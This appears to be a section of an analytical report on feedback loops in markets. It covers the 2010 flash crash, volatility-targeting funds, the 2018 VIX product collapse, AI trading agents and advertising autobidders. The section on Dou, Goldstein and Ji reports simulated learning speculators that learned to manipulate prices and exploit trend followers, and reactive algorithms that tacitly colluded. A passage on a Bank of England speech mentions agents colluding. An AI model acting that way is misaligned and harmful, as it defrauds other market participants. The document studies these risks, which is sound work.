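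The figures in Kirilenko and colleagues' paper allow a rough estimate of the loop gain. While prices were falling, traders exchanged 498,542 contracts, compared with an average of 62,003 during the same minutes on the previous three days. The algorithm sold about 35,000, or 7 percent of the total. A rule based on the previous minute's volume lags when volume is rising, which may be why the share stayed below 9 percent.

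Volume was thus about 437,000 contracts above normal, including 35,000 that the algorithm itself sold. If those sales set off all the rest, each contract led to 11.5 more, adding 12.5 to volume in total. The loop gain was then 0.09 × 12.5, or about 1.12, slightly above the 1 needed for the loop to grow by itself.

This assumption is generous, because other traders were selling heavily too. Kirilenko and colleagues classify accounts as fundamental sellers if their net sales over the day were at least 15 percent of their total trading. These accounts sold 94,101 contracts during the fall, compared with 8,428 in the same minutes of a normal day, and the algorithm accounted for only 37 percent of the 94,101. If every extra contract this group sold set off the same amount of trading, each led to about four more, and the gain was about 0.46. A loop with that gain would nearly double the volume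 and then settle.

The true figure could lie between the two. Some of the other sellers probably sold because the price was falling, which the algorithm had helped to cause, so part of their trading belongs to the loop. The gain could also have been well above one for part of the 13 minutes over which it was averaged.

High-frequency traders contributed less to the surge in volume than the hot-potato description suggests. When each contract is counted once, by its seller, they account for about 29 percent of the extra volume. Opportunistic traders, Kirilenko and colleagues' term for a mixed group that includes arbitrageurs, account for 39 percent. High-frequency traders' share of all sales fell from 38 percent in the same minutes of the previous days to 31 percent during the crash.

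Their most intense trading also came too late to have caused much of the fall by increasing the algorithm's sales. About 55,000 contracts changed hands in the 15 seconds before the pause, which allowed the algorithm to sell roughly 5,000 more under its volume target. Since the algorithm based its sales on the previous minute's volume, it would have made most of them after the pause, when the price was rising.

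The price recovery is further evidence against a simple loop. The algorithm had sold 35,000 contracts by the time of the pause. To finish within 20 minutes, it must have sold the other 40,000 in about six and a half minutes, more than twice as fast as before, yet the price rose. Fast selling tied to volume was not enough to push the price down once buyers had returned.

### Lehalle's model

Lehalle describes the crash as a loop between two markets. The algorithm sells futures to market makers, who earn money by standing ready to buy and sell and do not want to hold a large position. To protect themselves, they sell a matching basket of shares. Many buyers of those shares are also market makers, who protect themselves by selling futures. These sales raise futures trading volume, so the algorithm sells more.

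Let v be the algorithm's sales in one minute, U the futures volume that the broker expects per minute, and m the number of times the market makers complete this circuit in a minute. (Lehalle calls the last number N.) His formula for the next minute's sales is

v_next ≈ 0.08 × (m × v + U).

The factor is 0.08, although his example is an order at 9 percent. This makes little difference. He also assumes, for simplicity, that market makers buy every contract on every circuit, which favours growth.

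The loop gain in this formula, as printed, is 0.08 × m, so growth is explosive only if m is above 12.5. Lehalle gives m as 1.1 in his text and as 2 under his chart, which makes the gain 0.088 or 0.16. For m = 2, the algorithm's sales settle within about three minutes at 0.095 × U, 19 percent more than without the loop. For m = 1.1, the increase is about 10 percent. Lehalle describes the result as "explosive", so his chart may come from a different version of the formula.

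With the exact factor for a 9 percent order, 9/91, the threshold is about ten circuits a minute. This matches the earlier result that each contract must set off about ten more. Lehalle's model therefore describes a possible mechanism, but it would explain the crash only if market makers passed contracts among themselves five to ten times as often as he assumes.

### A simulated market with a volume-following seller

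Paulin, Calinescu and Wooldridge (2018), in *Understanding Flash Crash Contagion and Systemic Risk*, tested sellers of this kind in a simulated market. Its traders follow simple rules based on the groups that Kirilenko and colleagues identified, including 16 high-frequency traders. After an initial period, a distressed seller arrives and sells at whatever price is available. Its two settings are the maximum size of each order, as a percentage of the previous minute's volume, and the average time between orders, from 1 to 60 seconds.

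Paulin and colleagues ran 77 combinations of the two settings 100 times each and counted a flash crash whenever the price fell by more than 5 percent within five minutes. Crashes became more likely as orders became larger or more frequent. For any time between orders, crashes almost never happened below a critical order size. In a sample run, the crash came when buy orders had fallen almost to zero, as they did on 6 May.

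Paulin and colleagues set the size of each simulated order to up to 9 percent of the last minute's volume, to match the real seller, and chose an average of 10 seconds between orders because their results suggested that this was reasonable. With those settings, a crash follows within about two minutes. But at six orders a minute, the simulated seller can sell up to 54 percent of that volume. The real algorithm's target participation rate was 9 percent in total, which corresponds to one such order a minute.

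The simulation suggests that a volume-following seller can be harmless at one setting and cause a crash at a slightly higher one, but it does not show that a 9 percent participation rate is above that threshold. It also does not separate the effect of the feedback loop from that of selling speed, because every seller in it follows volume. Testing this would require adding a seller that sells just as fast but on a fixed timetable, and comparing how often the price crashes.

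### Rival explanations

Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported that many traders did not accept that one fund's order had caused the crash. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe* gives Waddell & Reed's reasons for doubt: the market normally absorbs trades of this size easily, the company was one of about 250 firms trading the E-mini during the sell-off, and the price rallied during its trade. The price did rally while the algorithm sold about 40,000 contracts after the pause, more than half the order, but it was falling while the algorithm sold the other 35,000.

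The Chicago Mercantile Exchange also defended the order as a legitimate hedge, consistent with market practice. It pointed out that the order made up only 1.3 percent of the day's volume, and less than 9 percent of the volume while it was running. The second figure is weak evidence of whether the order did harm, because an algorithm with a 9 percent target will end up with about 9 percent of the volume or less, even if its own selling has caused most of the rest. The exchange argued more persuasively that the mood of the market was already evident before the order, since the other fundamental sellers sold about 59,000 contracts during the fall.

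Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse. These traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts, so they could not absorb an order of 75,000. They also adjusted their holdings to price changes in almost the same way during the fall as on the previous days. On those days they made 34 percent of the sales in which the seller accepted the best available bid, but 55 percent of the last 100 such sales before the price dropped to a new level. In a calm market, this selling only brings small price changes forward by a few milliseconds, but in a falling market it can speed up the fall. Kirilenko and colleagues also believe that it makes trading costlier for slower market makers, who then hold less and leave the market less able to absorb large orders, although they could not measure this cost. Their explanation requires a large, fast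 sale, whatever rule the seller was following.

Menkveld and Yueshen (2018), in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, blame a breakdown in arbitrage. When futures become cheap relative to shares, arbitrageurs buy the futures and sell the shares, so a seller of futures indirectly reaches buyers in the stock market too. If the arbitrageurs stop, the seller can rely only on buyers in the futures market. Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence suggestive. Such a breakdown would help explain why an order that was small relative to the whole US stock market had such a large effect. It is also compatible with the volume loop, because the algorithm would have kept selling after the arbitrageurs left.

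Accounts differ on how aggressively the algorithm sold. The data company Nanex argued that it only posted offers for buyers to accept. The journal version of *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, cites Menkveld and Yueshen's finding that half of the algorithm's orders were market orders, which trade immediately at the best price available. It also cites research by David Easley and two co-authors, who found signs of abnormal order flow in the hours before the crash, so the market was probably fragile before the fund began to sell.

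Five years after the crash, US authorities brought a case against Navinder Sarao, a London trader. They accused him of spoofing, which is placing orders with the intent to cancel them, to make it look as if many people wanted to sell. They said his orders had contributed to the imbalance in the E-mini market on 6 May. In 2016 he pleaded guilty to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud. The plea establishes that he manipulated the market, but not that he caused the crash. Prosecutors described similar conduct on many other days, when no crash followed, and said he had switched off his main program at about 2:40, before the final plunge. Cancelled orders do not count as volume, so they could not have sped up the fund's algorithm directly, but they could have discouraged buyers and so made the algorithm's sales more damaging.

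### How much of the crash the volume target explains

The size of the order explains only a small part of the fall. In *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, Kyle and Obizhaeva (2016) used more than 400,000 trades in individual stocks to estimate how far a sale of a given size usually moves prices. Their method predicts a fall of 0.61 percent for the fund's order, but the actual fall was 5.12 percent. They suggest that the unusual speed of the sale caused the difference.

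They found a similar gap in a crash three days after the stock market crash of October 1987. The futures market fell by 22 percent in the later crash, while their method predicts a fall of about 6 percent. The press identified the seller as George Soros, whose theory of reflexivity appears earlier in this report. As in the previous case, the trades took minutes and the price recovered quickly. Two cases are not many, but they suggest that the speed of selling matters a great deal, whatever rule produces it.

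On 6 May, the volume target made the algorithm sell faster as trading volume rose. Kyle argues in *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash* that the surge in volume sped up the order in this way and probably increased its temporary effect on the price. By the earlier calculation, the algorithm would have sold about 6,100 contracts at normal volume during the 13 minutes of falling prices. It sold about 35,000, so the target added roughly 29,000.

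Those 29,000 contracts were about 31 percent of everything the fundamental sellers sold during the fall. The volume target accounts for a larger share of the selling pressure if we count only the contracts that intermediaries and short-term traders had to absorb. Many of the fundamental sellers' contracts went to investors who wanted to keep them. Subtracting those investors' net purchases leaves about 34,000 contracts, and 29,000 is 85 percent of that.

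The better measure depends on what the other traders would have done if the fund had sold more slowly. If they had traded the same amounts, most of the excess supply would have disappeared, and the crash might have been much milder. If buyers were already leaving for other reasons, a slower order would have helped much less. Nobody can simulate the afternoon to find out, because the rules of the other algorithms are not public.

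The volume target was therefore probably a substantial cause of the crash, but not enough to cause it alone. It explains why the order kept accelerating as buyers disappeared. The evidence that the loop also grew by itself is weak, because it depends on the most generous of the estimates above.

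## Trading positions tied to prices and volatility

On 6 May 2010, people had already decided how much to sell, and the volume target set how fast the algorithm sold it. Many other funds use recent prices to decide how much to sell. A volatility-targeting fund, for example, holds fewer shares when prices have been moving a lot, to keep the swings in the value of its clients' savings roughly the same size. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) cites an estimate that investors hold up to $2 trillion under some form of volatility management.

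### One round of a volatility target

The fund's rule is

share in stocks = target volatility / measured volatility, up to 100 percent.

Suppose a $10 billion fund targets daily moves of 0.6 percent in its value, and the market has been moving by about 1 percent a day. The fund then keeps 60 percent of its money, $6 billion, in stocks.

The fund can update its volatility measure as the agents in Kohli's model do, by adding 94 percent of yesterday's variance (volatility squared) to 6 percent of the square of today's price change. If prices fall by 3 percent, the variance goes from 1 to 0.94 × 1 + 0.06 × 9 = 1.48, and volatility rises to 1.22 percent. The target share in stocks is now 0.6/1.22, or 49 percent. The fund is worth $9.82 billion, with $5.82 billion in stocks, so it sells $0.98 billion of stocks.

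Other funds with the same rule also sell. Suppose their combined sales deepen the day's fall to 3.5 percent. Measured volatility rises to 1.29 percent, and the fund sells another $0.28 billion. This second sale is 28 percent of the first, so the loop gain is about 0.28 and the fall settles at 3.7 percent. If these funds managed four times as much money, and their sales moved the price four times as far, the second sale would be slightly larger than the first. The original 3 percent fall would then grow to almost 10 percent, stopping only because the funds would have far fewer shares left to sell.

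A test on a quiet day would miss most of this effect, because after a fall of only 0.5 percent, each further percentage point of decline makes the fund sell about a third as much as it does after a 3 percent fall. A 3 percent rise also increases measured volatility and makes the fund sell, but those sales dampen the rise. The fund buys back more slowly than it sells, because half of a single day's effect on measured variance remains 11 trading days later.

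Some rules respond to losses instead. With portfolio insurance, a fund worth $100 million might set a floor of $80 million and keep three times the difference between its value and the floor, or $60 million, in stocks. If stocks fall by 10 percent, its stocks are worth $54 million and the whole fund is worth $94 million. The difference is then $14 million, so the rule allows only $42 million in stocks, and the fund sells $12 million. According to Kohli, institutions managed $60–90 billion of shares under such formulas in October 1987, when the US stock market crashed.

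### Endogenous risk

The economists Jón Danielsson and Hyun Song Shin named this problem in their essay *Endogenous Risk* (2003). They distinguish exogenous risk, which comes from outside the system, as an earthquake does, from endogenous risk, which comes from shocks that people inside the system create, or amplify by reacting to them. Their best-known example is London's Millennium Bridge, which began to sway soon after it opened in June 2000. Pedestrians adjusted their steps to the sway, which brought them into step with each other and made the bridge sway more. So many people would almost never fall into step by accident, but the moving bridge gave them all the same signal.

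A fund that estimates volatility from past prices treats it as independent of the fund's own trading, even though its sales affect the next estimate. Danielsson and two co-authors showed in 2004 that prices become more volatile if every bank has to follow the same value-at-risk limit, a cap on the loss that a bank expects to exceed only rarely. The limit may be sensible for each bank, but it makes all of them sell together. *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (2023) argues that past data can mislead regulators who want to use AI to keep the whole system stable, because financial firms amplify stress and change their behaviour in response to regulation.

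### The collapse of 5 February 2018

The clearest case of such a loop in a live market involved products that let investors bet on volatility. The VIX index uses option prices to estimate how much the US stock market will move over the next month. Traders can buy and sell futures on it. The issuer of an inverse-volatility product sells these futures and promises investors the opposite of the futures' daily percentage change, so investors profit on calm days.

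To keep that promise, the product has to adjust its position every day. Suppose it has $1 billion in assets and has sold $1 billion of futures. If the futures rise by 10 percent, it loses $100 million and has $900 million left, but the futures it has sold are now worth $1.1 billion. It therefore has to buy back $200 million of them.

Other products promised twice the daily change, for investors who expected volatility to rise. A $1 billion product of this kind holds $2 billion of futures. If the futures rise 10 percent, it has $1.2 billion in assets and $2.2 billion of futures, but it needs $2.4 billion, so it also buys $200 million. Products on opposite sides of the bet therefore had to buy the same futures at the same time, shortly after the stock market closed.

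Together these products had about $4 billion in assets at the end of 2017, so a 10 percent rise in the futures price required them to buy about $800 million of futures. If buying that amount raised the price by another 10 percent, the loop gain was one.

On Monday 5 February 2018, US stocks fell by 4.1 percent and the VIX rose from 17.3 to 37.3. The Bank for International Settlements explained in its quarterly review that March that traders could predict when volatility products would have to buy VIX futures. Traders began to bid up the futures before the products bought, which increased the amount the products needed to buy. At 4:08 p.m., about 116,000 contracts changed hands within a minute, roughly a quarter of the market. The largest inverse product, Credit Suisse's XIV, lost about 96 percent of its value that day. Its terms allowed the bank to close it after a daily loss of 80 percent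 or more, and the bank did so later that month.

The loop explains the collapse of the products better than the fall in stocks. The stock market closed at 4 p.m., before the heaviest buying of volatility futures. Earlier purchases may have added to the fall, because dealers who sell these futures often protect themselves by selling stock futures, but most of the 4.1 percent drop had already happened by then. It is also unclear how much volatility-targeting funds sold that day.

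Another issuer, ProShares, kept its products open but reduced their target exposure. Its inverse fund now aimed for −0.5 times the daily change in the futures instead of −1 times, and its leveraged fund for 1.5 times instead of twice. For each $1 billion in either fund, a 10 percent rise in the futures then required purchases of $75 million instead of $200 million. This cut the products' contribution to the loop gain by more than 60 percent and did not require anyone to predict the next shock.

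### Speculators that learn to exploit trend followers

The traders who bid up volatility futures that afternoon knew in advance how other agents would react. A learning agent may be able to discover such reactions for itself. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, a working paper by Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji, studies this possibility in a simulated market. Some investors follow trends, buying after prices rise and selling after they fall. Arbitrageurs trade against mispricing, but only within limits. Learning algorithms act as a few speculators who know how the asset's true value is changing.

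*AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) describes algorithms that each keep a table of the estimated profit from every action in every situation. After each action, the algorithm updates the entry with the result, and it experiments less over time. The simpler version only reacts to past results. The planning version also accounts for how its current action will change the situation it faces later.

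The planning algorithms learned to manipulate the price together. When the true value rose, they bought enough to push the price well above it, and trend followers bought because the price was rising. The algorithms then sold at the inflated price, which eventually returned to the true value. Suppose the value rises from $100 to $102. The algorithms buy at an average of $103, the trend followers push the price to $108, and the algorithms sell to them at an average of $106. When the price is back at $102, the algorithms have made $3 a share and the trend followers have lost $4 on each share they bought at $106.

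The trend followers' target is reflexive, and the speculators profit by moving it. The algorithms were not instructed to do this and did not communicate. The simpler, reactive version did not produce the same price path. In a companion study, however, reactive algorithms learned to trade less aggressively against each other, which raised their profits and made prices less informative. When prices contained little noise, each algorithm avoided trading aggressively because doing so would trigger aggressive trading by the others. When noise was high, a few bad outcomes were enough to make the algorithms avoid aggressive trading.

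Goldstein says the evidence comes from simulations because theory cannot yet handle several large learning algorithms at once, and market data do not reveal which traders use which algorithm. He argues that experiments on algorithms should carry over to real markets better than experiments on people, because an algorithm has no awareness of being in a laboratory. This is persuasive about the algorithm itself, but real markets may differ from the simulation, since trend followers may change their rule after losing money and other speculators may enter. Goldstein also expects human traders with their own sources of information to remain in the market, and he and his co-authors are still studying how they interact with AI traders. The work therefore shows that planning agents can learn this strategy, but not how often it would be profitable in practice.

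### AI wealth managers that sell together

Kohli's October 2026 model covers AI agents that manage savings for millions of clients. Each simulated agent forms a view of 20 large US stocks, chooses a portfolio, checks its risk and trades. Half of the agents have a volatility target. Thirty percent halve their clients' exposure to stocks after a loss of more than 15 percent. Clients also talk to their agents more often after large market moves, which leads to more trading.

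Kohli measures the harm by the five-day fall that the agents' own trading causes in the worst 1 percent of cases. This fall was 0.62 percent when agents managed 1 percent of the market, 1.41 percent when they managed 5 percent, and 2.16 percent when they managed 15 percent. It was about 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as with conventional automated advisers that had the same views but reviewed each client once a month on staggered dates. That ratio is imprecise (1.82, give or take 0.79, at a 5 percent share).

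When one model provider served about 80 percent of users, as in the chatbot market in September 2026, the agents' views were only as diverse as those of two independent investors. Replacing that provider with ten equal ones did not reduce market-wide selling, because an agent that comes to prefer one stock usually sells another to buy it. Similar views therefore crowd agents into the same stocks without making them leave the market. Having several providers did limit the damage from an error by one of them. The same error caused a fall of 1.05 percent if the provider served 80 percent of agents, but 0.19 percent if it served 10 percent.

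The remedies that worked changed how the agents traded:

| Change, with agents managing 5 percent of the market | Effect on the worst falls |
|---|---|
| Ten equal model providers | 0% (±5) |
| Spreading each trade over five days | −24% (±6) |
| Giving agents different settings for their risk rules | −52% (±6) |
| Capping agents' trades at 10 percent of daily volume once they pass 20 percent | −35% (±4) |
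| The last three together | −63% (±4) |

The combination had no measurable cost for clients. Adding random noise to each agent's views was counterproductive, because it multiplied trading and, at the highest noise level, made the worst falls 12 percent larger.

The best remedy depends on the rule the agents follow. When every agent had a volatility target, varying the settings reduced the worst falls by 65 percent, while slower trading reduced them by only 19 percent. All the agents saw the same rise in volatility, most of which they had not caused, so trading slowly did not remove it. When every agent cut its exposure after losses, slower trading reduced the worst falls by 34 percent, and varying the settings had no clear effect.

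Most of the damage in this model comes from agents reacting to the same event at once, and little comes from a growing feedback loop. Kohli assumes that each additional sale moves the price less than the one before, which keeps the loop weak. The estimated loop gain reached only 0.06 even without that assumption and with risk rules for every agent. But the model advances one trading day at a time, so it cannot represent a loop that lasts only minutes, like the one in 2018.

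Kohli also replayed past crises with the agents added. With 10 percent of the market, they deepened the 2020 crash, a fall of about 40 percent, by 8.6 percentage points. They did not deepen the much slower fall of 2008, because they sold early and began buying back before the market reached its lowest point. For 2018, the estimated effect was 0.9 percentage points, plus or minus 1.5, so it could have been zero.

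The agents in the model follow fixed rules, and their share of the market is an assumption, because large-scale data on trading by real wealth-management agents do not yet exist. The model also leaves out professional traders who might buy when the agents sell, or sell ahead of them.

### How many language-model traders it takes

In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) recorded how three language models traded a single position, then filled a simulated market with hundreds of agents that made decisions the same way. With 400 agents, one alarming headline crashed the market in every run. Each agent sold everything in a single order, and all the orders arrived within one decision cycle.

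A second experiment is closer to a feedback loop. Wang and Saxena simulated a crash the size of the one in 2010, with the price falling 9.2 percent. Adding 400 agents whose model sells as prices fall increased the drop to 17.3 percent. Automatic halts and strict loss limits outside the language model removed both effects.

The number 400 applies only to this simulated market. The brokerage Robinhood had already reported more than 150,000 accounts with trading agents by September 2026, according to Wang and Saxena. But those accounts do not all hold the same stock, and a small account barely moves a large company's share price. The share of a stock's trading that comes from agents likely to sell at the same moment is a better guide to the danger than the number of agents.

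### AI agents in live markets

The crashes of 1987 and 2018 involved fixed formulas. The evidence that AI agents choosing their own trades could cause market-wide harm comes from simulations, and Bank of England officials have mostly described the danger as a future one. In *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), a speech given on 30 June 2026, Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, said that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly. She said that if agents respond in similar ways to the same triggers, they "could amplify volatility in stress", especially if their objectives drift from the original ones.

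Wang and Saxena write that the Bank warned in mid-2026 that AI agents could trigger a market meltdown, but Breeden's speech was more cautious. She used the word "meltdown" only when asking whether markets need a way to limit or stop trading if faulty AI models cause one.

Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, gave a speech called "Principals and Agents" on 11 November (Bank of England, *Speeches*, 2026). The next day, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reported Hall's view that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers. The first two dangers match what Dou, Goldstein and Ji found in their simulations.

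Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the committee believes firms have so far made limited use of such agents in the most important financial functions. Of the firms that completed the full October survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, 46 percent had agents that could act within set restrictions, and 2 percent had agents with broad autonomy. These figures cover financial services in general, so they do not show how many agents trade.

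The Bank is also running its own simulations. In April, Breeden told Parliament that its tests would focus on herding that could amplify sell-offs, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). In one project, with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's central bank, language-model agents manage portfolios in a simulated market so that researchers can see which design features lead the agents to herd.

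## Advertising bids tied to a return on spending

Trading agents react to prices and volumes that a whole market produces. In advertising auctions, agents affect each other more directly, because the price one agent pays is often another agent's bid. Lucier, Pattathil and colleagues note in *Autobidders with Budget and ROI Constraints* (2023) that most major advertising platforms now offer automated bidding, and that the bidding agents mostly compete against each other.

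### How an autobidder follows its target

A website auctions advertising space each time someone opens a page. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. If one advertiser bids $5 and another bids $3, the first wins and pays $3. Bidding $6 would not have changed the price, because an advertiser's own bid determines only whether it wins.

Advertisers can't set bids by hand for millions of auctions, so they set only a goal and leave the bidding to an agent called an autobidder. According to *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising* (Aggarwal and Badanidiyuru, 2024), the agent predicts how well each possible placement would perform and turns the goal into a bid. The platform or an outside company may run the agent.

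A common goal is a return-on-spend target, the least value the advertiser wants for each unit of money spent. Paes Leme, Piliouras and colleagues (2024), in *Complex Dynamics in Autobidding Systems*, give the example of an advertiser who will pay at most $2 per purchase on average, which is a target of 0.5 purchases per dollar. The autobidder then has to

maximise Σ v_j x_j, subject to τ × Σ p_j ≤ Σ v_j x_j.

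Here v_j is the value of item j, x_j is 1 if the bidder wins it and 0 if not, p_j is the payment and τ is the target. Dividing every value by τ turns it into dollars. A click with a 10 percent chance of leading to a purchase is then worth $0.20, and the constraint is that total payments must not exceed total value. The difference between the two is the slack:

U = Σ (v_j x_j − p_j).

The autobidder bids each item's value times a single multiplier, m. With a multiplier of 1, it never pays more for an item than the item is worth, but a higher multiplier can be better. In an example from Paes Leme and colleagues, a bidder with a multiplier of 1 wins items worth 8 for a total of 7. Another item is worth 7 and costs 8. Raising the multiplier to 7/6 wins that item too. The bidder then pays 15 for items worth 15 and still meets its target, because the savings on the other items cover the extra spent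 on this one.

The autobidder therefore raises its multiplier when there is slack and lowers it when payments exceed value. In Paes Leme and colleagues' model, the multiplier changes at a rate equal to the slack:

dm/dt = U.

If the multiplier stays between 0 and some limit B, the average slack over a period of length T is within B/T of zero. In the long run, the advertiser then gets the return it asked for, even if the bids never settle.

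The advertiser sets the required return, but the actual return depends on rivals' bids. When a rival raises its bid multiplier, the autobidder pays more for the same items and has to lower its own multiplier to meet the required return. The rival then pays less and adjusts its multiplier in response.

### Two bidders and two items

*Chaos in Autobidding Auctions* (Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) studies a market small enough to work through by hand. Two autobidders compete for the same two items in every round. One values the first item at $2 and the second at $1, and the other has the opposite values. If both have the same multiplier m, each wins the item it values at $2 and pays the rival's bid of m dollars, so its slack is 2 − m dollars.

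Each autobidder then updates its multiplier by the rule

m_next = m × e^(η × (2 − m)),

where η is the step size. If K stands for e^η, each dollar of slack multiplies the bids by K. Starting from a multiplier of 1, the rule gives:

| Round | K = 1.5 (η ≈ 0.41) | K = 3 (η ≈ 1.10) | K = 5 (η ≈ 1.61) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.50 | 3.00 | 5.00 |
| 2 | 1.84 | 1.00 | 0.04 |
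| 3 | 1.96 | 3.00 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 1.99 | 1.00 | 5.18 |
| 5 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 0.03 |
| 6 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.73 |

The figures also equal each advertiser's spending in dollars. In round 0, both pay $1 for an item worth $2, leaving $1 of slack. With the small step, the multipliers rise to 2, where each advertiser pays what its item is worth. With the largest step, both raise their bids fivefold at once, so each pays $5 for an item worth $2. That is $3 too much, so the rule divides their bids by 125.

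Near the settled point, each round multiplies a small gap by 1 − 2η. This loop gain is 0.19 for K = 1.5, −1.20 for K = 3 and −2.22 for K = 5. The bids settle if η is below 1, which matches the general threshold for loops. At K = 3, they alternate between 1 and 3 forever. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that the rule can produce chaos when K is 5 or more.

The rule determines every bid exactly, but in the chaotic range a tiny difference in the starting multipliers grows until the later multipliers are very different. If both bidders start at 1.01 instead of 1 with K = 5, their multipliers are 4 percent higher than in the table after three rounds and 16 percent higher after six. After 15 rounds the multiplier is 0.77 instead of 0.36. An advertiser who knew both bidding rules perfectly, but the current multipliers only to within 1 percent, could forecast spending well for the next round but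 could hardly forecast it for the fifteenth.

Average spending is easier to forecast, so an advertiser in a market like this could plan its spending for a quarter but not for a day. Each round changes the logarithm of the multiplier by η times the slack. As long as the multiplier stays within bounds, the slack must therefore average out to zero, and average spending approaches $2 a round. Over the first 12 rounds at K = 5, it is $2.02, although single payments range from 2 cents to $5.63. Simulations by Anagnostides and colleagues also show the averages approaching the settled values.

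In another of their examples, large steps also reduce the average value the advertiser gets. A single autobidder buys from many small items, each with a fixed minimum price, and changes its multiplier by η times the slack. With small steps, it settles at a value of 2 and spending of 2. With large steps, the multiplier follows the logistic map, a textbook example of chaos, and average value and spending both fall. At η = 3, both averages are about 1.33, based on the known long-run behaviour of the logistic map. The autobidder still meets its return target on average, but the advertiser gets a third less value.

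No other agent reacts in that example, so the target is not reflexive, and the cause is the autobidder's own overshooting. Someone who sees erratic bids should therefore check the step size before attributing them to competitors.

The two-bidder chaos is also fragile. It occurs only if the bidders start with exactly equal multipliers, because any difference between them grows. It also depends on multipliers below 1, which make a bidder turn down items that cost less than they are worth. Anagnostides and colleagues point out that a floor of 1 removes the chaos. Even then, the bids would not settle. With K = 5, they would alternate between 1 and 5.

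### Stable states, cycles and motion that almost repeats

Paes Leme and colleagues let multipliers change continuously, so their results do not depend on overshooting from large steps. They begin with the same two bidders and two items. The multipliers can rest at 2 each, but this point is unstable. If bidder A's multiplier is slightly higher, bidder B pays more and cuts its own multiplier, which lowers A's price and lets A bid higher still.

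The process ends with A's multiplier at about 2 and B's at 1. A wins both items, paying $2 for the one worth $1 to A and $1 for the one worth $2, so it spends $3 on $3 of value and meets its target. B wins nothing and spends nothing, so its slack is zero and its rule leaves its multiplier unchanged. The reverse outcome, in which B wins both items, is equally stable. A tiny initial lead decides which advertiser ends up winning nothing, and the total value falls from $4 to $3.

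Paes Leme and colleagues prove that two bidders' multipliers always converge if values vary smoothly and the multipliers stay bounded. With three bidders, the multipliers may not converge. Suppose each bidder usually wins one item, and the bidder before it in a ring sets the price. If bidder 1 raises its multiplier, bidder 2 pays more and cuts its own. Bidder 3 then pays less and raises its multiplier, which makes bidder 1 pay more and cut the multiplier it had raised. In simulations, three random starting points all led to the same repeating cycle.

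Whether the bids settle depends on whether the ring has an odd or even number of bidders, because each link reverses the direction of a change. In an odd ring, a rise in one bidder's multiplier comes back as pressure to lower it, so the bids cycle. In an even ring, the rise comes back as pressure to raise it further, and the ring locks into one of two states in which high and low multipliers alternate from bidder to bidder. In simulations, a ring of five bidders cycled and a ring of four locked. Adding one advertiser could therefore turn a stable market into a cycling one, although real markets rarely form such simple rings.

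A market of nine bidders, in three linked groups of three, produced motion that almost repeats. The motion combines two rhythms that never exactly realign. It is still fairly predictable because it is regular and a small error in the starting data does not grow exponentially.

The payment rule makes a large difference. Paes Leme and colleagues prove that in a first-price auction, where winners pay their own bids, all multipliers converge to 1 whatever the structure of the market. They also simulated a market that cycled under second prices, this time charging winners a weighted average of their own bid and the second-highest bid. The bids settled once the weight on the winner's own bid reached about 15 percent. The proof assumes that autobidders still multiply all values by one factor. That may not be their best strategy in a first-price auction, so real agents might behave differently if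 the payment rule changed.

### Chaos without large steps

Nine bidders produced complicated but regular motion, which left open whether continuous adjustment could produce chaos. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that a suitable set of autobidders can imitate a broad class of systems as closely as desired. This class includes Chua's circuit, a simple chaotic electronic circuit whose voltages and current never settle or repeat.

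Some quantities in the circuit push others up, but an autobidder that raises its bids usually pushes its rivals' multipliers down. The construction therefore adds "mirror" autobidders. If the original autobidder's multiplier is m, its mirror's stays close to 3 − m. When the original's multiplier rises, the mirror's falls, so a third bidder whose price depends on the mirror pays less and raises its own multiplier. Items with carefully chosen minimum prices reproduce the rest of the circuit.

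Anagnostides and colleagues checked numerically that the imitation is chaotic too. Small gaps between two histories grew at a rate of about 0.142 per unit of the model's time, doubling roughly every five units. At that rate, measuring the starting multipliers ten times more accurately would extend a useful forecast by only about 16 units.

This result is harder to dismiss than the two-bidder example because it does not depend on equal starting points, large steps or bids below value. But it requires a market that the researchers designed item by item. It proves that return targets can lead to chaos, but does not show how often this would happen in a market that nobody designed.

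### How much value survives if bids never settle

Unsettled bids might matter little if the advertisements still went to advertisers who valued them highly. Researchers study this with a measure called liquid welfare, the most that all the advertisers together would be willing to pay for what they received. Each advertiser adds either its budget or the value of what it won at its target price, whichever is smaller. Suppose an advertiser has a budget of $100 and is willing to pay an average of up to $2 per click. It adds $80 to liquid welfare if it receives 40 clicks, but only $100 if it receives 60, because its budget would not cover the full $120.

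Gaitonde, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Budget Pacing in Repeated Auctions*, prove a guarantee for autobidders that follow only a budget, and Lucier and colleagues extend it to autobidders that also have a return target. In both cases, expected liquid welfare over T rounds satisfies

W ≥ ½ W* − error,

where W* is the best possible expected total. The error grows roughly with the square root of T while W* normally grows in proportion to T, so over a long campaign it becomes a small fraction of the total. The proof never asks whether the bids settle.

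The argument compares each round with the best possible allocation. Suppose advertiser A wins an item in the best allocation, but a rival won it in the actual auction. If A bid at least the amount that would meet its return target on that item alone, the rival had to pay at least that much, so the payment covers the lost value. If A bid less, its budget must have been limiting its bid. Over any stretch of rounds where this happens, A spends close to its planned budget, which is also the most it could have contributed to the best total. Advertisers who respect their limits never pay more in total than the liquid welfare they receive, so the losses covered by payments are no larger than the welfare achieved, which gives the factor of one half.

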